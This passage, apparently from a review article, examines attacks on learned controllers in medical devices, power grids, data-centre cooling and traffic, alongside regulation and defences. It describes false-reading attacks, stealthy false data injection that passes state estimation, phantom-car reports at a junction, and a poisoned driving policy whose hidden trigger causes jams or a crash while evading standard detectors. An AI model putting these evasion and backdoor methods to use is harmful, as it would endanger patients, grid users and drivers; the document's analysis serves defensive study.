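The limits gave better protection than the alarms because they capped how much any bad data could influence the agent. Both trials also left unusable data out of policy updates. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) explains that the Oralytics agent still stored such data so the team could examine them later.

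Falling back on random actions wouldn't suit every treatment. Sending toothbrushing reminders at random is harmless, but giving insulin at random would be dangerous. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* instead adds a safety limiter to an insulin agent. If the glucose sensor is wrong, any part of a limiter that relies on it could fail along with the agent, but a fixed maximum dose per hour would still apply.

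Testing an agent that keeps learning is also harder than testing a fixed one. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that researchers can validate such an agent only once the trial is over. Until then, the team can check that the software works but can't be sure that the policy is good.

### What regulators allow

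US rules don't forbid a medical device from learning while in use. A maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the model, along with the tests each change must pass and its risks. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) also covers changes that software makes automatically. The agency "will consider" plans for these and suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates. The guidance isn't binding. The current version, from 2025, keeps the same three-part plan.

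Makers have hardly used this freedom. In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Of the 794 AI devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 had any change plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. China is stricter and does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In the EU, an update can require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers often sell fixed models to avoid the cost.

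Locking a device, like freezing any policy, protects it from poisoning in daily use but not from false observations or an existing backdoor. A locked sepsis agent would still act on a false lactate result, and its patients and laboratory equipment would keep changing. National monitoring might also miss gradual harm because, as *AEGIS* notes, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a slow decline in performance.

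The 2024 guidance offers some protection when makers retrain a device. They should keep test data separate from training data and generally collect them at different sites, so an intruder at one hospital would find it hard to corrupt both. They should also compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. They should not install a change that fails its tests unless they can resolve the failure. The guidance also includes a question about whether the maker has a plan for going back to an earlier version.

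An attacker can still exploit retraining. The guidance mentions drift in the data as a possible trigger for retraining, and an attacker could fake such drift, as Korycki and Krawczyk warned for data streams. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition, because the earlier data included too few of them, and adapts it to individual hospitals. Retraining could improve these patients' treatment, but each false record would have more influence in such a small group. If a hospital supplied both the training and the test data for its own version, an intruder there could corrupt both.

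## What does this mean for power grids and road traffic?

The power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses, so a single false meter reading will be inconsistent with nearby readings. Grid engineers can therefore check their data against physics without knowing what a controller has learned, and traffic engineers can do something similar by counting cars. A patient's lactate result can't be checked against other readings in this way. The grid and traffic checks have gaps, though, and they do not help against one attack on a self-driving car in which every reading was true.

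### Where learned controllers run

The best evidence that reinforcement learning controls real energy equipment comes from data-centre cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that has set the airflow in one of the company's data-centre regions since 2021. On average, the fans used 20% less energy and water use fell by 4%. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres.

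Meta trains the agent in a physics simulator because an agent learning on the live plant might overheat the servers. An intruder would need access to the simulator, or to the historical sensor records that each simulated run starts from, to poison the training.

Other cooling agents also learned offline. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports energy savings of 14–21% in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials that saved 13% in a commercial building and 9% on a university campus. The survey leaves out Google's data-centre cooling because no public primary source confirms that a reinforcement learning controller runs it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with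 the algorithms.

Deep reinforcement learning is still mostly a proposal in grid control rooms. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of the German one, uses a tool called GridOptions to suggest ways of relieving overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts it among the first AI-based tools in a control room, but *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes its method as dynamic programming combined with expert rules. At the Swiss operator Swissgrid, AI has activated balancing energy without human approval since 2025, while operators keep an overview, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, which doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

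NESO, the British system operator, found that 13 operators had tools for choosing the grid's layout that were partly developed and operational, and it considers the technology to be at an early stage. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that reinforcement learning agents for this task are available as open-source software, but their developers intend them to advise a human operator. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, has presented similar agents trained on a benchmark network.

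For now, then, false readings and tampered policies are a more immediate danger to these systems than poisoning during use.

### An attack on a voltage controller

Rooftop solar panels can push up the voltage on local power lines at midday, and evening demand pulls it down. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a deep Q-learning agent to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal level. They simulated the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard test grid with 123 connection points, and added 20 solar installations. The agent adjusts inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour.

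The attacker had full access to the policy and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal level. Chung and Zhang tested two attacks over 50 simulated days. One calculated the false readings in a single step, and the other refined them over 20 steps.

| | No attack | Single-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.1 | −23.3 | −20.0 |
| Voltage violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |

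The refined attack caused almost twice as many violations as the single-step attack but lowered the reward less. The reward also includes energy losses and wear from switching, so an operator who watched only the reward would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. A violation isn't a clear sign of an attack either, because even the undisturbed agent had about one every two hours when demand varied by up to 20%.

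When Chung and Zhang trained an agent against the refined attack, it had no violations under either attack, and its reward without an attack was slightly better than the original agent's. An agent trained against the single-step attack still had 257 violations under the refined one. The test attacks had the same perturbation budget as those used in training, so larger perturbations might still succeed.

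Chung and Zhang didn't test a detector, but this attack should be fairly easy to detect. In the refined version, 44% of the altered readings moved by the full 10%, twice the permitted deviation. A simple alarm on extreme readings would flag many of them, but it would also go off during a real voltage problem, when the operator most needs the agent to act.

Other studies disturb the grid itself rather than the readings. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes an adversary that disconnected power lines while agents from a grid-operation competition tried to keep a simulated network running. Training the winning agent against this adversary made it more resilient, which should also help when a storm brings down a line. But in experiments on a 14-bus grid, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents still struggled in adversarial settings.

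*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) used a grid of the same size to map which readings of generation, demand and line flow are most vulnerable to disturbance. Engineers could use such a map to decide where a second meter would help most.

Attackers may also be able to reach the grid through building controllers. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies false observations that lead agents to alter electrical demand. If the rooms stayed comfortable, a building manager might have no reason to suspect an attack.

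### Measurements that have to agree

Grid operators already run a check called state estimation. It relates the meter readings $z$ to the state of the grid $x$:

$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix $H$ describes how each meter should respond to the state, and $e$ is measurement noise. The software finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits all the readings and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, is too large.

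Suppose two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts to a town, and the town's meter reads 100. If an attacker changes the second line's reading to 30, the line readings add up to 90 and no longer match the town's meter. If each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt, the 10-megawatt gap is almost six standard deviations.

This check avoids much of the trouble with benign shift. On a hot evening, the lines might carry 75 and 50 megawatts and the town might use 125. A newly trained agent might split the original load evenly, 50 and 50. The readings agree in both cases, so neither change triggers an alarm. A learned transition model is less reliable in states that a policy rarely visits, but engineers know $H$ from the wiring rather than learning it from the agent's data.

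Checking whether meter readings contradict each other requires an up-to-date wiring diagram of the grid, because an agent that switches lines changes the wiring with every action. If the software uses an old diagram, true readings will seem to contradict each other. A broken meter also fails the check.

The blind spot is a set of false readings that agree with one another. In the example, the attacker could lower the second line's reading to 30 and the town's to 90. In general, an attacker who adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any false shift $c$ in the state, produces

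$$z + a = H(x + c) + e$$

which looks like a real state with ordinary noise. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured the mismatch on a simulated 14-bus grid and found it to be 0.0039 both with and without such an attack. To do this exactly, the attacker must know the grid's layout and control every affected meter.

Securing the right meters can make such attacks detectable. In the example, securing only the town's meter isn't enough, because the attacker could raise one line's reading by 10 and lower the other's by the same amount. Securing any two of the three meters is enough, since together they determine what the third should read. A large grid needs at least as many secured meters as there are unknowns in its state.

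Monitoring the communication network doesn't remove the need for this. In recordings of real control messages, Hoque and colleagues' detector caught 87–98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11–35% of those that changed the values inside the messages. It examined message headers, which don't contain the values. The detector also raised false alarms in 2.4% of its two-minute windows, or about 17 a day.

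### Comparing the grid with its past

When false readings agree with one another, a defender can still check whether the grid state they imply is plausible. Hoque and colleagues tried two such tests on a simulated 118-bus grid with changing demand. The first predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can evade it by changing the readings slowly, because the trend adapts to the false values.

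The second test learns which combinations of values normally occur together and measures how far the current state is from them. This distance depends on the size of the false shift, not on how slowly it built up. The test caught every attack in which the false angle grew by at least 0.05° per step. At 0.02° per step, it caught 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for the trend test. It also raised false alarms in only 1.1% of clean runs, compared with 6.7% for the trend test. Attackers can still evade the second test by coordinating changes at many points so that the combined values are close to normal.

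This test compares current behaviour with past behaviour, however, so benign shift becomes a problem again. A new solar farm, or an agent that has learned a different way of switching lines, could create combinations that the grid has never had. The experiment varied demand but didn't include a learning controller, so it can't show how many false alarms such changes would cause.

Hoque and colleagues also measured how much the passage of time alone affects a detector. They used recordings of normal operation and five kinds of attack on a laboratory grid, cut into half-second windows. They scored the detector by its average F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0.96 when the windows were shuffled before testing. When the detector was trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, it averaged 0.88, and its worst result was 0.77. Four other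 kinds of model also lost accuracy.

Each recording covers only minutes, so conditions can drift enough to worsen a detector's performance in very little time. Even the lower score may be too high, because every type of attack has its own recording and the detector may partly have learned to recognise the recording session. None of the six classes is an equipment fault, so it is unknown whether the detector would mistake a fault for an attack.

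### Phantom cars at a junction

Some traffic agents count queues from radio messages that vehicles send. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a real junction in Cologne controlled by a frozen policy that relied on such messages. The attacker controlled the reports from one approach road and could only add cars to them, up to 10 or 20 per lane.

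| | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Agent, no attack | 5.3 s |
| Agent, no attack, 20% more traffic | 8.3 s |
| Agent, up to 10 phantom cars per lane | 15.4 s |
| Agent, up to 20 phantom cars per lane | 27.2 s |
| Fixed timetable | 38.9 s |

The attack hardly changed the wait on the attacker's own road, but with up to 10 phantom cars per lane, it raised the average wait on the other three roads from 3.2 seconds to 14.8 seconds. An attacker could therefore use the same false reports to cause delay or just to get more green time.

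When attackers could only add phantom cars on one road, those who knew nothing about the policy did about as much damage as those with full access to its weights. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect the junction very little, and engineers would do better to secure the reports. The policy in the table was more vulnerable than most. Across five separately trained agents, 10 phantom cars per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

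An operator would notice the longer waits, which are well beyond what 20% more traffic causes. But a concert could raise traffic by far more than 20%, so the operator couldn't identify an attack from the waits alone. The agent's choices wouldn't be enough either. The attacked road's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%, which is also how a good controller would respond to a real queue.

Counting the cars that leave gives better evidence, because a queue has to obey

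$$\text{new queue} = \text{old queue} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures}$$

Suppose three real cars are waiting in a lane, but the reported queue also includes ten phantom ones. If one car can leave every two seconds, a ten-second green should let about five through, but a sensor in the road counts only three. If the count falls short at every green, the reported queue is probably false, or a stalled car is blocking the lane. A camera could distinguish the two. This check works like the sum of power flows in the grid example, but it is less exact because cars also turn into driveways and park.

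Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reports from different roads are consistent and whether a queue has grown faster than is physically possible. They haven't yet tested any defence.

In their results, the agent still produced shorter average waits than the timetable under both attacks, so falling back to the timetable after a correct alarm would have lengthened waits. An operator might do better to keep the agent running and replace the suspicious road's counts with typical ones for that hour. A better timetable could outperform the attacked agent, however.

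### A backdoor that responds to true readings

Traffic can jam without any outside cause. When human drivers try to hold a steady speed on a circular track, small differences grow until some cars repeatedly stop and start. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road. One was a self-driving car whose deep reinforcement learning controller observed the speed and position of its own car and the car ahead. Within about 50 seconds of taking over, the controller had smoothed out the stop-and-go waves.

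Controllers with the same purpose have since been used on public roads. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tested speed control policies trained in simulation on about 100 cars on a busy motorway near Nashville. The trial studied traffic smoothing and fuel use, so it offers no evidence about attacks.

In *Stop-and-Go*, the attacker supplies the controller and has retrained it on 80,000 genuine samples mixed with 800 poisoned ones. The trigger is a particular combination of the controlled car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A malicious driver in front can create it by driving in a certain way. The sensor readings are accurate, so authenticated messages and duplicate sensors would not reveal the attack.

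Wang and colleagues first checked whether the trigger samples would stand out from the genuine data. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point $x$ lies from the average $\bar{x}$, taking account of how the values usually vary together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and correlations of the genuine data. For example, if a high speed and a short gap are each common but rarely occur together, the distance for that combination will be large. A limit of 26.98 enclosed 99% of the genuine data. The centres of the triggers for the two attacks were at distances of 15.48 and 8.8, so a detector with this limit would have treated both as normal driving.

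The first attack made the car brake and then accelerate, which brought the stop-and-go waves back about 25 seconds later. These waves look like the ones that arise naturally, and they travel away from the attacker, so investigators would struggle to find their source. The second attack made the self-driving car hit the car in front, whose driver could claim on the insurance. It worked in all 20 simulated runs, and in the example Wang and colleagues describe, the crash came one second after the trigger. Without the trigger, the attacked controller's average total reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller.

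Wang and colleagues then tried two detectors on the retrained network. Spectral signatures, which the BAFFLE experiments also used, couldn't separate the poisoned samples from the genuine ones. For activation clustering, the researchers used the silhouette score to measure how distinct its two groups were. For each sample, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to samples in its own group and $b$ the average distance to those in the other group. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4, the score is 0.75. A defender would suspect poisoning if the score was clearly higher for the suspect data than for clean data. The scores were 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data.

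The genuine data already form two distinct groups, perhaps because the car is usually either speeding up or slowing down. A hidden group of poisoned samples therefore makes little difference to the score.

At the trigger, with a slower car about two metres ahead, the clean controller braked and the compromised one accelerated. A separate emergency brake with a fixed limit could override the policy in such situations, preventing the crash without detecting the backdoor. It wouldn't stop the congestion attack, in which every manoeuvre is ordinary driving.

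To detect that attack, engineers could run a second controller from another supplier on the same readings and check whether the two choose different actions. In the congestion example, the clean controller would have accelerated gently where the compromised one braked fairly hard. But two clean controllers also choose different actions at times, so engineers would first have to measure how often.

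### A detector for a driving agent

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues studied false sensor readings instead of a backdoor. Their agent drove on a simulated motorway. It observed the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and could speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. Three attacks altered its observations to make it constantly brake, speed or change lanes.

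The detector flags unusual activations in the policy's network. Pintor and colleagues fitted 11 standard anomaly detectors to 500 clean samples, each from a different episode, then tested them on 1,000 clean samples and 1,000 from each of three attacks. At the largest perturbation, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and nine of the 11 detectors scored at least 0.99 on all three attacks.

They also tested whether an alarm could prevent crashes, using one of the best detectors with its false-alarm rate set to 10%. After an alarm, the car was supposed to stop in the emergency lane. The crash rate under attack fell sharply.

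This result is much weaker evidence than the AUROC. The detector judges each step separately, and an episode can last up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, a full-length episode with no attack would have a 98.5% chance of at least one, so the car would stop on nearly every trip. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but the rate would still be far too high for a real car.

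Pintor and colleagues also ended each simulation at the alarm instead of simulating the stop. The car therefore couldn't crash after an alarm, even though pulling over in fast traffic is risky. Even a detector that raised alarms at random would have reduced the crash rate in this test.

The high AUROC suggests that a much stricter threshold could still catch many of these attacks. But the clean samples came from the same simulated traffic as the training samples. The experiment didn't include changes such as roadworks or a much busier motorway, which might also produce unusual activations.

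### What operators are told to do

The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs meant to mislead the model.

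These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets 2 December 2027 as the latest date for them to start applying to systems of this kind.

Article 15 sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It doesn't require developers to tell poisoning from a benign shift, so measures that limit the harm from both could help them comply. But the article may not apply to an agent that only saves energy or shortens queues, because such an agent may not count as a safety component.

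Guidance for industrial control systems is more practical but not binding. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Under the guidance, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, test models continuously, maintain human oversight, and include AI in their incident response plans.

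Continuous testing of a learned controller should include benign changes that could cause false alarms. Before relying on a detector, a grid operator might replay data from a heatwave, a failed meter and a policy update through it. An incident plan should also specify who may switch the agent off and what will run in its place.

### How much time, and who takes over?

Power grids and road traffic differ in how quickly harm occurs and in what can replace the agent, but there are also large differences within each field.

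| Controller | How soon harm can follow | Independent evidence | Who or what can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Probably minutes, as the room warms | Temperature sensors inside the servers | The building's conventional control system |
| Grid voltage or switching | Seconds to hours, depending on the fault | Meters that have to agree with one another | Control-room staff; automatic protection that disconnects equipment |
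| Traffic lights | Minutes, as queues grow | Cars counted at the stop line, cameras | A timetable, or a conventional controller that responds to traffic |
| Self-driving car | About a second | A separate radar or camera | An emergency brake; an attentive driver, if there is time |

Energy systems have better physical checks than road traffic. If a cooling operator responds to an alarm by running the fans at full speed until someone has inspected the sensors, a false alarm does little more than waste some electricity, so the detector can be fairly sensitive. A false alarm about a power line can do much more harm, because disconnecting a healthy line pushes its load onto others.

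In traffic, the difference between signals and vehicles is larger. At a signal, an engineer has time to check a camera before a false queue causes serious congestion, and a wrong decision mostly delays drivers. In the simulated crash, a person would have had one second to notice the alarm, judge it and brake. A car's safeguard therefore has to act automatically, and because false alarms are inevitable, its response has to be safe even when nothing is wrong.
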